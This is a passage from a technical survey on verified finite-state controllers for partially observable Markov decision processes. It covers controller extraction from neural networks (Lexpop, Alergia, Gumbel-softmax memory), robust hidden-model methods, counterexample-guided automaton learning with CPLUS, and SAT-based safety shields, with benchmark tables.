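Alergia uses a statistical test to determine whether two nodes are alike. Suppose the network listened in 90 of 100 visits to one node and in 70 of 100 visits to another. A χ² test of homogeneity, which measures how far the counts deviate from a common proportion, gives 12.5. This is well above the usual cut-off of 3.84 for a 5 per cent error rate, so Alergia keeps the nodes apart. The more common test for Alergia, based on Hoeffding's inequality, would merge them, because the proportions differ by 0.20 and the test requires a difference of about 0.27 at this sample size. Hudák and colleagues chose the χ² test because it separates memory nodes better, although it produces slightly larger controllers.

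Neither test helps much with rare histories. If the counts were 9 of 10 and 7 of 10, the χ² value would be only 1.25, and Alergia would merge the nodes unless their subtrees differed further down. If the network's behaviour corresponds to some finite-state controller, Alergia converges to that controller as the data grow without limit, but with a finite sample it may merge histories that the network treats differently. The user also has little control over the size of the resulting controller, and the method works poorly when there are many actions and observations.

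### Extraction with a discrete memory

The second method trains another network to imitate the first, but limits its memory to a fixed number of nodes. Hudák and colleagues call it a self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network, or SIG. At each step it receives an observation and a vector m with one entry per memory node. It outputs a probability for each action and a vector p of scores for the next node. Training minimises the cross-entropy between its action probabilities and the first network's recorded actions, so it learns to give those actions a high probability.

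A finite-state controller would draw its next node at random, with probabilities given by the softmax of p, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum. But training needs gradients, and a random draw has no useful gradient. SIG therefore uses

y = softmax((p + g) / τ),

where g contains independent random numbers from the Gumbel distribution and τ is a temperature. Picking the largest entry of p + g would select each node with exactly the right probability. The formula replaces this hard choice with a smooth one that comes closer to it as τ falls.

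For example, the scores (2, 1, 0) correspond to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the random numbers 0.2, 0.9 and −0.3 to the scores gives 2.2, 1.9 and −0.3. At τ = 1, y is about (0.55, 0.41, 0.05), a mixture of nodes that no finite-state controller could store. At τ = 0.1, it is about (0.95, 0.05, 0), almost a definite choice of the first node. SIG gradually lowers the temperature during training.

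Lexpop then builds the controller by filling in a table. For each node and observation, it feeds the network a vector with a 1 for that node and 0 elsewhere, and records the probabilities for the actions and the next node. Finally, it removes nodes that are unreachable from the start. An earlier technique rounded each memory value separately, so the number of possible nodes grew exponentially with the number of values. Ten values with two levels each would give 1,024 possible nodes. With SIG, the user specifies the number of nodes.

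In preliminary experiments, Hudák and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the network with discrete memory from the start, but the discrete memory hampered exploration and training converged much more slowly. Lexpop therefore uses continuous memory to find good behaviour and discrete memory only to copy it.

### Seven models and a 30-minute limit

Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, which alternates between exploring beliefs and searching for controllers, on seven models with 4,800 to 520,000 states. SAYNT had 30 minutes for each model. Lexpop took about 23 minutes to train a network and another two to eight to extract a controller. SAYNT is deterministic, so it ran once. Lexpop ran with ten random seeds, and the table shows the average of the middle half of its results. The last three rows show probabilities of reaching a target, the others show expected rewards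 or negative costs, and higher values are better in every row.

| Model | States | SAYNT | Network, simulated | Alergia controller | SIG controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
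| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Lexpop's controllers beat SAYNT's on the five largest models. Each comparison has a reported p-value of 0.00098, or one in 1,024, which is what a sign test gives when all ten runs favor the same method. On the three largest models, SAYNT relied mainly on an initial policy without memory and did not improve on it. Lexpop raises the probability of reaching the target from SAYNT's 0.58 to about 0.85 in evade-n17, and from 0.40 to 0.58 in drone-2-8-1.

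SAYNT did better on rocks-16, where the SIG controller's cost was about 32 per cent higher. Extraction explains little of this difference, because the network itself had a cost of 48.17 before extraction. PPO had learned a worse policy than SAYNT could compute from full knowledge of a fairly small model. In maze-10, the network did slightly better than SAYNT in simulation, but after extraction there was no significant difference.

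The SIG controllers in this experiment had only three nodes, the maximum that Hudák and colleagues allowed. Three nodes can be enough because the controller also uses the current observation, which may reveal a lot about the state. Evade-n17 has 158,000 observations for its 314,000 states, so an observation leaves about two possible states on average. A three-node controller for this model is still a table with 474,000 entries. Drone-2-8-1 has only 889 observations for 520,000 states, and its extracted controllers fall 0.03 short of the network.

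To evaluate a three-node controller on drone-2-8-1, Storm has to solve equations for up to about 1.6 million pairs of states and nodes. Alergia's controllers had between 4 and 20 nodes on average, and in the worst case verification took six times as long with Alergia as with SIG.

### One controller for many models

A controller that works well in one model may fail in a slightly different one. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) defines a hidden-model POMDP as a finite family of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transition probabilities and rewards. One of these POMDPs is the true model throughout a run, but the agent doesn't know which. A controller's robust value is its lowest value across the family.

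Suppose listening in the two-door problem is 85 per cent reliable in one model and 65 per cent reliable in another. The controller that waits for a lead of two then has a robust value of 0.775, its probability of success in the second model. A controller that waits for a fixed lead needs a lead of five to reach 0.95 in both models, and this takes nine nodes instead of three. Uncertainty about the model can therefore increase the memory that a controller needs.

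Checking a controller against every model separately is slow when there are thousands, so Galesloot and colleagues use PAYNT to find the model on which it performs worst. They first merge the models wherever an action has the same effect in all of them. Once the controller is fixed, the only remaining choice is which model applies, and PAYNT searches the resulting family of Markov chains for the lowest value. This value is a lower bound on the controller's performance across the entire family.

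The RFPG algorithm uses this search to improve the controller. It finds the worst model for the current controller, takes ten gradient steps to improve the controller on that model, and searches again. Improving the controller on one model can make it worse on another, so the robust value can go down as well as up, and RFPG returns the best controller it found before the time limit. A heuristic fixes the controller's number of nodes at the start by running SAYNT on a few members of the family.

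The largest test was a power-management problem with about 131,000 models of up to 737 states. The best alternative method reached 64 per cent of RFPG's robust value, but it had trained on only ten models because the full family was too large for it. RFPG reached 91 per cent when it was also limited to ten, so most of its advantage came from the algorithm and some from access to the whole family.

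Lexpop's robust version also looks for worst cases. It trains a network on a few random models, extracts a controller and uses PAYNT to find the model in which this controller does worst. It then adds that model to the training set and continues to train the same network. The newest model gets about 60 per cent of the 256 simulators, and each older model gets 0.4 times as many as the one added after it. After five more rounds, a model has one or two simulators left. The network trains on a small part of the family of models, but PAYNT checks every extracted controller against the whole family.

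The choice to add worst-case models matters. In a drone problem with 3,200 models, training became unstable when Hudák and colleagues added random models instead, and the controller's robust value fell far below the network's performance on its training models.

They compared robust Lexpop with RFPG on seven families, with a one-hour limit and ten seeds:

| Family | States | Models | RFPG | Lexpop with Alergia | Lexpop with SIG |
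|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 |
| network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −161.01 | −163.15 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 |
| moving_obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 |

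Lexpop beats RFPG when the individual models have many states, and the number of models in the family matters much less. It loses on obstacles-8-5, the largest family, whose models have only 380 states each. The likely reason is how the two methods compute gradients. At each step, RFPG solves equations over every pair of state and node, which is precise and practical for a few hundred states. Lexpop estimates its gradients from sampled runs, so they are noisier, but the computation required depends far less on the number of states.

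The largest differences in the table are on drone-2-6-1 and moving_obstacles. RFPG could not finish even its first iteration on these models with the planned controllers, so Hudák and colleagues reduced them to a single node, which leaves no memory. The values of 0.01 and 0.59 therefore compare a memoryless controller with one of up to ten nodes. They show that RFPG needs too much computation at this size, but not how well it would do with the same memory.

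Avoid-large is a fairer test because RFPG could use up to four nodes there, and Lexpop still did significantly better. The two are close on the smaller avoid problem. Only the Alergia version of Lexpop did significantly better there, and RFPG's best single run was slightly better than the best run of either Lexpop version. The comparison also leaves out the power-management family, the largest on which RFPG had been tested.

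### Ranges of probabilities

A finite family of models suits uncertainty about where an obstacle stands, but it is less suited to a probability known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.8. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) deals with such intervals, which describe infinitely many models. Its algorithm, rFSCNet, also alternates between learning a controller and finding a model on which that controller performs badly.

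The algorithm computes an approximate policy for one model within the probability intervals and trains a recurrent network to imitate it. It then clusters the network's hidden states, and each cluster becomes a memory node of a finite-state controller. It evaluates this controller exactly by dynamic programming, choosing the worst permitted probabilities at every step. The evaluation lets these probabilities vary with the memory node, which they would not do in a real environment with fixed probabilities, so the resulting bound is valid but may be too pessimistic. Finally, a linear program selects a single model with fixed probabilities for the next round of training.

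On an aircraft collision-avoidance problem in which the pilot's responsiveness lies between 0.6 and 0.8, rFSCNet's median worst-case cost over 20 runs was 103.3. An earlier method based on convex optimisation reached about 116. No policy can have a cost below 94.2, the best possible value when the agent sees the full state.

The algorithm's weak point is the policy that the network imitates. The fastest approximation assumes that the agent will see the true state after one step, so it gives no value to gathering information. Galesloot and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the algorithm's weaker result on the Intercept problem, where the earlier method did better with three memory nodes. Lexpop learns from rewards and doesn't have this flaw, but Hudák and colleagues did not compare the two methods experimentally because they solve different problems.

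### What "verified" means here

Storm certifies the value of a controller, but this value may still be too low for safe use. The verified controller for drone-2-8-1 reaches its target with probability 0.58, so 42 per cent of runs fail. If the required probability were 0.95, only intercept-16 among the three reachability problems would meet it. The certificate for the drone controller is as sound as the one for intercept-16, but it proves that the controller is inadequate. It does not rule out a better controller.

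Safety is even harder to judge from expected rewards. In a small grid example, Galesloot and colleagues subtract 100 each time the agent hits an obstacle. If the same penalty applies in obstacles-8-5, RFPG's winning value of −205 would be consistent with about two collisions per run on average in the worst model. A designer who cares about collisions would do better to have the model checker compute the probability of a collision for the same controller.

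Exact values are useful when results vary between runs. A designer can train ten controllers, keep the best one and report its value without correction. With simulated values this would be misleading, because the best of ten estimates is probably inflated by luck.

The certificate also applies only to the extracted controller, not to the network. In drone-2-8-1 the network did a little better in simulation, 0.61 against 0.58, but a designer who used it instead would give up the guarantee, however closely the two agree. If they chose the same action with probability 0.999 at each step, independently of earlier steps, they would agree throughout a run of 600 steps only 55 per cent of the time. If the extracted controller imitates the network poorly and performs worse, Storm computes a lower value, and the certificate is still correct.

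This lower value shows the first effects of larger problem size. In avoid-large, the gap between the network and the extracted controller widened as the network improved. Hudák and colleagues then replaced the imitating network's discrete memory with one that stores real numbers. Its performance matched the original network's, so the limit on memory caused the gap. More nodes might narrow it, but Storm would also have to solve a larger system of equations.

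All these values also depend on the model. A hidden-model POMDP relaxes this dependence because the guarantee holds for whichever member of the family is the true one, but it does not cover an obstacle in a position that no member includes. The final check also needs every state written out. PPO could still train on a simulator too large for Storm to analyse, but there would be no exact value for the result.

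The single-model version of Lexpop runs this check once, after training. If the value is 0.58 and the requirement is 0.95, a user can't tell from the value alone which decisions caused the failures or where the controller needs more memory.

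## Learning from the model checker's counterexamples

When a controller fails a check, a designer can see where it does badly, because the model checker computes the probability of success from every pair of state and memory node. The model checker can also list the runs that end in a bad state. Hudák and colleagues don't use this information when they train on a single model, but other methods use it to decide what to learn next.

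### Retraining where the controller fails

*Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a loop for recurrent networks. The method first solves an easier problem in which the agent sees the full state. It then simulates the resulting policy and keeps only the sequences of observations and actions. A recurrent network learns to predict each action from the observations before it.

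In this first version, the designer writes the controller's memory by hand. A typical rule moves the controller to its next memory node whenever an observation repeats. The network supplies only the action probabilities for each observation and node, and a model checker then evaluates the controller on the POMDP.

If the controller fails the check, the method marks a state as critical when the probability of violating the requirement from that state exceeds a set limit. For each observation after which the controller might move into a critical state, a linear program chooses new action probabilities. It maximises the lowest success probability among the states that share the observation, taking the success probabilities of the states that follow from the last check. Suppose two cells look alike. In one, going left succeeds with probability 0.9 and going right with 0.2, while in the other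 the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. The linear program makes the controller go left half the time, which gives a success probability of 0.55 in both cells.

This compromise is used to generate new training runs from the critical states. The network then trains on more examples of situations where the controller failed, and it can use earlier observations to tell the two cells apart. But the linear program improves each choice only locally, so a round of retraining can make the controller worse overall.

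The 2020 follow-up, *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, extracts the memory from the network instead. An encoder compresses the network's hidden state into B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. This gives at most 3ᴮ memory nodes, and simulated runs determine which ones the controller needs. The controllers in the paper's experiments have between 2 and 16 memory nodes.

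A failed check can now have two causes. The network may have learned too little, or the controller may have too few nodes to reproduce what the network learned. To choose between them, the method looks at how evenly the controller spreads its choice over the actions at the critical pairs of state and node. The measure is the entropy

H(μ) = −Σₐ μ(a) log μ(a),

where μ(a) is the probability of action a and the base of the logarithm is the number of actions. With four actions, H is 1 if all are equally likely and about 0.12 if one has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. If the average is above a threshold such as 0.5, the method treats the choices as arbitrary and retrains the network. Otherwise it allows the controller more memory.

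In a small example, the agent cannot distinguish between three starting states and has to reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one node that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. Its entropy is zero, so the method adds memory, and a controller with two nodes that alternates between up and down meets the requirement. Using low entropy as the signal to add memory is only a heuristic, because a badly trained network can also have low entropy, and more memory would then only copy its mistakes more closely.

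### Results up to four million states

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, combined these parts and tested the complete loop. In their main benchmark, a robot with a limited field of view crosses a grid while avoiding fixed obstacles and one that moves at random. On a 4 × 4 grid, an extracted controller succeeds with probability 0.92. PRISM-POMDP, a tool that approximates the space of beliefs, reaches 0.93 on the same grid but runs out of memory at 5 × 5. On a 30 × 30 grid with about four million states, the loop finds a controller with a success probability of 0.97 after 17 hours, but it times out at 40 × 40.

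The problem is easier than those four million states make it look, because the robot has only 256 possible observations at every grid size and obstacles are sparser on the larger grids. The training runs for the grids of size 20 and 30 even came from a 10 × 10 grid. This does not affect the guarantee, because the model checker evaluated the controller on the full-size grid.

The benefit of extracting the memory from the network is clearest on problems that need a lot of memory. In a 25 × 25 grid where the robot recognises only the goal, the expected cost is 531 with the handwritten memory and 35 with the extracted memory. The 2020 paper reports results within 2 per cent of the optimum, but this holds for only some of its benchmarks. On a maze with 23 states, its controller has a cost of 13.29, about 10 per cent above the 12.04 that a conventional solver found.

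The loop does worse on RockSample, in which a rover can check whether a rock is valuable before drilling. On one version with 801 states, the extracted controller earns 15.0 and a conventional solver earns 19.2. The training runs come from a policy that observes the full state and therefore never checks a rock. Carr and colleagues got even this result only by forcing the rover to check rocks occasionally. The counterexamples can show where a controller fails, but new runs from a fully informed policy still contain no examples of gathering information.

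On the 5 × 5 navigation grid, training took 66 per cent of the running time and verification less than 1 per cent. On the largest grids, building and checking the Markov chain took much longer and caused most of the timeouts. Retraining improved the controllers over about eight rounds, and the number of critical states fell. However, the experiments did not include retraining on the same amount of ordinary data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the counterexamples.

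### Learning an automaton from queries

The loop also isn't guaranteed to succeed under any condition. Chakraborty and colleagues replace the network with an algorithm for learning automata, which gives them a condition that guarantees success. Their method, CPLUS (counterexample-guided policy learning using sampling), builds on L*, which Angluin published in 1987.

L* identifies an unknown finite-state machine using two kinds of query. A membership query returns the machine's output for a chosen input sequence. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed machine is correct and, if not, returns an input sequence on which it differs from the unknown machine. For a controller, the inputs are observations and the outputs are actions.

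The algorithm stores the results in an observation table. Each row stands for a history and each column for a possible continuation, and the entry gives the actions that the unknown controller would take during that continuation. Suppose the unknown controller for the two-door problem waits until one side leads by two growls. Part of its table is then:

| Growls so far | Action if the next is from the left | Action if the next is from the right |
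|---|---|---|
| none | listen | listen |
| left | open right door | listen |
| right | listen | open left door |
| left, right | listen | listen |

The first and last rows are identical, so L* treats these two histories as the same memory node. Three distinct rows remain, which are the three nodes of the familiar controller. Before it proposes a controller, L* extends every history in its main list by each possible observation. If an extension's row matches none in the list, L* adds the extension to the list. The table is closed when every extension has a match, and these matches define the transitions between nodes. The number of distinct rows determines the number of nodes, so the designer doesn't have to choose it.

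Two histories with identical rows may still need different nodes, because they might differ only after a continuation longer than any in the table. L* relies on the equivalence query to find such cases.

L* can also compress a policy that another tool has computed. In *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*, Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) use a modified L* to learn an automaton far smaller than the policy's original table. Their heuristics sometimes improve the policy as well. Compressing a policy takes much less computation than searching for a controller from scratch, but another tool first has to solve the POMDP well enough to supply the policy.

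### A planner and a model checker in one loop

CPLUS answers membership queries, which Chakraborty and colleagues call action queries, using DESPOT, a planner that chooses one action at a time, so it does not need a complete policy in advance. Given a history, DESPOT samples possible futures and arranges them in a sparse tree of beliefs. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each belief, explores the most promising branches and returns the best action at the root. CPLUS stores this action so that a repeated query for the same history gives the same result.

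DESPOT maximises discounted reward, so Chakraborty and colleagues translate safety into a reward of −1 for entering a bad state and 0 for everything else. Without discounting, 1 plus the expected reward would equal the probability of staying safe. With a discount factor λ below 1, the later a failure occurs, the less it counts. They used DESPOT's default of 0.95, and at that value a policy that is certain to fail after 100 steps scores about 0.994. A factor closer to 1 reduces the error, but how close it must be depends on how late the policy's failures occur.

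CPLUS answers the equivalence query by passing its controller to Storm, which computes the exact probability of staying safe in the product Markov chain. If this probability is above the threshold α, CPLUS returns the controller, even if the planner would have acted differently. If not, Storm collects the most probable unsafe runs until their total probability reaches the permitted failure probability of 1 − α.

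If the planner's own policy meets the threshold, then in at least one run in this collection there is a history after which the planner and the controller choose different actions. If they chose the same actions along every run, the runs would be just as probable under the planner's policy, which would then also fail with probability at least 1 − α and miss the threshold. CPLUS compares the two along each run until it finds the disagreement. It then uses a technique by Rivest and Schapire to extract a later part of the run, which it adds to the table as a new column.

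In a boundary case, a finite collection of failing runs is not enough. If the threshold is zero and a controller is certain to fail eventually, any finite set of these runs may still have a total probability below 1.

### The robot that leaves the grid

Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate the loop with the robot described earlier, which sees only the colour of its cell and whose moves succeed with probability 0.9. It starts at the left edge of a grid four cells wide, and leaving the grid counts as unsafe. The robot must stay safe forever with probability above 0.7, so its probability of failure must be below 0.3.

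At the start, only one colour is possible, and the planner moves right. After one observation, it moves right again. The rows match, so the table is closed, and CPLUS proposes a one-node controller that always moves right.

Such a robot is certain to leave the grid eventually, but one run is enough for Storm to reject the controller. In that run, four successful moves take the robot over the edge, which happens with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, more than twice the permitted 0.3. CPLUS compares this run with the planner's choices and finds that the planner would move up after three moves to the right.

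CPLUS now adds a column for three further observations. From the start, the planner's next three actions are right, right, right. After one observation they are right, right, up. These two histories had the same row before, but now they need different nodes. After two observations only one move right remains, and after three there are none. Closing the table again therefore produces four nodes.

The result is the controller described earlier, which stays safe forever with probability 0.729, so Storm accepts it. If one of the robot's three moves to the right fails, the robot can't tell and carries on as if the move had succeeded. One counterexample was enough to increase the controller's memory from one node to four.

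### When the loop succeeds

Chakraborty and colleagues prove two properties. The first, correctness, is that any controller CPLUS returns stays safe with probability above α in the given POMDP. This guarantee depends only on the model checker, so it holds however badly the planner performs.

The second is relative completeness. Suppose the planner follows a regular policy, meaning one that some finite-state controller can represent, whose discounted score exceeds α + ε. If λ is close enough to 1 that this score differs from the policy's true safety probability by less than ε, CPLUS terminates and returns a correct controller. Each failed check reveals a disagreement with the planner, and L* can make only finitely many corrections before it reproduces the planner's policy, whose safety probability exceeds α.

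If the planner's policy is safe but not regular, CPLUS may run forever. A policy that acts differently at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would need an unlimited counter, and each counterexample could add nodes to the controller without completing it. CPLUS may still stop, because a simpler controller it builds may pass the check.

If the planner's policy is not safe enough, CPLUS may still find a good controller by chance. Otherwise, it may reach a point where the planner agrees with the controller along every run in the counterexample, and it then reports failure. By the argument above, this proves that the planner's policy also misses the threshold. A safe controller may still exist, and a better planner might find it. If the planner's policy is neither safe enough nor regular, CPLUS may keep running without producing a result.

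A user can't easily tell in advance whether DESPOT's choices form a regular policy. Chakraborty and colleagues also didn't calculate ε for the fixed discount factor of 0.95, so the theorem doesn't show that CPLUS had to succeed on any of their benchmarks.

### Mixed results against Storm and PAYNT

They compared CPLUS with Storm's belief exploration and PAYNT's search over controllers, limiting each tool to 600 seconds. The first benchmark consists of random grids in which a tenth of the cells are holes and all safe cells look alike. There were five grids of each size, and the table shows how many each tool solved at the given threshold.

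| Grid | CPLUS, 0.2 | CPLUS, 0.5 | PAYNT, 0.5 | Beliefs explored by Storm | Storm's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 17.8 million | 0 |
| 10 × 10 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 10.5 million | 0 |
| 15 × 15 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.4 million | 0 |
| 20 × 20 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3.2 million | 0 |

Storm's value of zero is only a lower bound, so it does not show that the grids are unsafe. PAYNT solved nearly all of them within about 0.01 seconds, using a single-node controller. Since all safe cells look alike, such a controller can only repeat the same action forever, which is usually enough on these grids.

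CPLUS therefore failed on large grids that have a trivial solution. Chakraborty and colleagues don't explain this decline, though they note that problems with longer horizons may be more sensitive to the fixed discount factor. Every success in the table came in the first round, before Storm had returned any counterexample, so these grids don't test learning from counterexamples.

The hallway benchmarks are a better test. In one, the robot must reach the target with probability 0.99 by moving right 50 times and then down, but it cannot tell the cells apart. CPLUS works with finite unsafe runs, so Chakraborty and colleagues added a deadline of 100 steps, after which missing the target counts as a failure. A controller that reaches the target before the deadline also meets the original requirement.

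CPLUS found a controller with 53 nodes in its second round, after 139 seconds, while PAYNT found none. PAYNT tries smaller controllers first, and with two actions and four observations, there are more than 10⁴²⁹ controllers with 53 nodes. L* avoids this search because one long column can separate many histories at once, as it did on the small grid. But Storm solved the same problem in about one second by exploring 156 beliefs.

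In another set of benchmarks, one card is missing from a small deck or appears twice, and the agent draws cards until it can guess which one. With a missing card and a deck of five, CPLUS found a controller with 118 nodes that succeeds with probability above the required 0.5, while PAYNT found none. When CPLUS took its actions from Storm's precomputed policy instead of DESPOT, the controller shrank to 47 nodes and the time fell from 45 to 16 seconds. This controller is much smaller than Storm's own policy, which covers 919 beliefs, but Storm's policy succeeds with probability 0.85, while the controller only had to exceed 0.5. With a duplicated card in a deck of five, CPLUS failed with either source of actions, while Storm reached 0.51.

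Storm or PAYNT also met the threshold on every reported benchmark that CPLUS solved, so the experiments do not show that CPLUS extends verified control to problems that could not be solved before. However, neither Storm nor PAYNT met the threshold on all of those benchmarks, which supports the recommendation by Chakraborty and colleagues to use CPLUS alongside the other tools.

They are also small, with at most about 400 states. The number of states matters less to L* than the number of observations, because L* extends every history in the list by every observation and also gives each observation its own column. Lexpop extracted three nodes on the drone model with 889 observations, and a three-node table for that model could have about 2.4 million entries before the first check. Many of those histories may be impossible, but the planner has to supply an action for each of the others. To reduce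 this number, Chakraborty and colleagues suggest symbolic automata learning, which can treat many observations together.

### Whether the earlier controllers had guarantees

In their discussion of related work, Chakraborty and colleagues write that methods which extract controllers from recurrent networks "do not provide formal guarantees", citing the 2021 paper. But Carr and colleagues describe the method in that paper as sound.

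The criticism is right about the network. The 2019 and 2021 papers both state that the result of checking the controller does not apply to the network it came from. The 2021 paper is somewhat confusing because it also describes its aim as providing guarantees for policies based on recurrent networks.

The criticism is wrong about the extracted controller, because a model checker evaluates it exactly, as Storm does for a controller from CPLUS. If both controllers meet the requirement, they have the same kind of guarantee.

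Unlike the earlier loop, CPLUS has a completeness result. If the planner's policy is regular and safe enough, CPLUS is certain to find a verified controller. The earlier loop stops after a fixed number of rounds and may not find one even if the network has learned a good policy. The planner, like the network, is unverified, and a robot that runs DESPOT directly also has to wait for it to plan at every step.

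## Shields that track the possible states

An agent can also run an unverified network or planner directly if another component, called a shield, blocks unsafe actions. Before the agent starts, an algorithm uses a model of the world to work out which actions are safe in which situations. At every step, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. The network or planner doesn't need to be verified, because the proof covers everything the shield permits. Lexpop and CPLUS certify a finished controller, but a shield also protects the agent during training, when it still acts largely at random.

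A shield can look up the current state when it is fully observed, but under partial observability it has to track the set of states the agent might be in. This set, called the belief support, is enough for almost-sure guarantees.

### Winning regions

A belief support is winning if some policy that starts from it reaches the goal with probability one and never enters a bad state. A winning region is a set of winning supports. The shield permits an action only if the next support will also be in the region, whatever the agent observes.

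This rule needs a region in which every support has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent inside. Otherwise, the shield will eventually have no action to permit. Every support must also have a path to the goal within the region, or the agent could end up safe but unable to reach the goal.

In the two-door problem, the support that contains only "tiger on the left" is winning because the agent can open the right door. The support that contains only "tiger on the right" is also winning, but the support that contains both positions is not, because the two winning policies open different doors. Two winning supports can be merged into a larger winning support only if the same policy wins from both. Any smaller support contained in a winning one is also winning, since the same policy still works. An algorithm therefore only has to store the winning supports that are not contained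 in a larger winning support.

### Searching with a SAT solver

A SAT solver takes a formula with true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015) uses one to find winning policies that need little or no memory. In the simplest case, the policy chooses its actions from the current observation alone. Some variables record which actions the policy may take after each observation, and others record which states it can reach. The formula requires at least one action per observation, marks every possible successor of a reachable state as reachable, and forbids bad states from being reachable. Further variables ensure that every reachable state has a path of at most k steps to the goal. The size of the formula depends on the number of states, observations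 and actions, so the solver does not have to list the supports.

The designer has to guess k and the amount of memory in advance, and the result is a single policy for one starting support. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2021) removes both restrictions. Its solver looks for any simple policy that wins from a support not yet in the region, then adds the supports from which that policy wins. The algorithm then gives the agent a new action, called a shortcut, which means "follow this known policy from here". In the formula, a shortcut leads to the goal from states where the known policy wins and to a bad state from all others, so the solver can use it only where it is safe. The search repeats until the solver finds nothing new. Real-valued ranks, which must fall along some path to the goal, replace the fixed limit k.

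Junges and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze in which three corridor cells look alike. The goal is below the middle cell, and there is a trap below each of the other two. A robot that might be in either outer corridor has to go up, but once it reaches the middle corridor it has to go down. Its observation is the same in both cases, so no policy without memory can succeed. In one round, the solver finds a policy that wins from the cells above the outer corridors. In a later round, it finds that the robot can go up from an outer corridor and then take the shortcut of switching to that policy.

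The winning region is sound after every round, so a user can stop the search early. But the search may end before it has found the largest winning region, since it only considers simple policies and shortcuts. The resulting shield would still be safe, but it would block more actions than necessary.

Junges and colleagues tested the algorithm on twelve grid problems, using one processor core and a 15-minute time limit. The table shows the larger instance of each problem type, except for Intercept, where it shows the instance with more possible supports.

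| Problem | States | Possible supports | Winning supports found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 |
| Refuel | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 3 |
| Evade | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 613 |
| Avoid | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 |
| Intercept | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 9.2 × 10⁴ | 116 |
| Obstacle | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 30 |

The number of supports is far below 2ⁿ for most of these models because all states in a support must match the latest observation. Obstacle has so many supports for its 65 states because nearly all its cells look alike. The number of states also doesn't predict the running time well. Rocks has a sixteenth as many states as Avoid but took as long, because it needed 284 rounds and Avoid needed four.

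For comparison, Junges and colleagues also gave Storm a compact description of the full decision process over supports. This method is certain to find the largest region, but it ran out of time or memory on nine of the twelve problems. They report that the SAT-based search also found the largest regions on their benchmarks, although they could confirm this directly with Storm on only three.

Finding one policy that wins from the starting point takes much less time than finding a large winning region. On Avoid, it took 40 seconds instead of 745, but the resulting region had only about 7 × 10¹⁰ supports. A shield built from that region would confine the agent to a small part of what is safe.

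### What the model has to contain

A winning region depends only on the graph of the POMDP, so the shield is the same whether listening is 85 or 65 per cent reliable. A wrong probability in the model would not affect an almost-sure shield, although it would invalidate the value Storm computes for an extracted controller.

If the graph includes transitions that cannot occur, the guarantee still holds only for pure avoidance. (One sentence in Carr and colleagues' shielding paper allows missing transitions instead of extra ones, but their formal definition and theorem are correct.) Reach-avoid properties require the exact set of possible transitions. Otherwise, the graph's only route to the goal from some region might use a transition that cannot occur, and the shield would let the agent enter a region from which it cannot reach the goal. Leaving a possible observation out of the model is as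 harmful as leaving out a transition. If a camera misreads a scene in a way the model rules out, the support can lose the true state, so shields for learned perception use estimated error rates.

Whether the agent reaches the goal also depends on how it chooses among the permitted actions. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) proves that an agent that chooses uniformly at random among them reaches the goal with probability one. A trained network that always takes its highest-rated action has no such guarantee and may move back and forth between two safe cells forever.

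### Deep reinforcement learning with a shield

In their shielding study, Carr and colleagues connected Storm to TF-Agents, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms. At each step, Storm updates the support and looks up the permitted actions, and a mask removes all others before the network chooses one. The network can also receive the support as an input, so the experiments separate the effect of better information from the effect of blocking actions.

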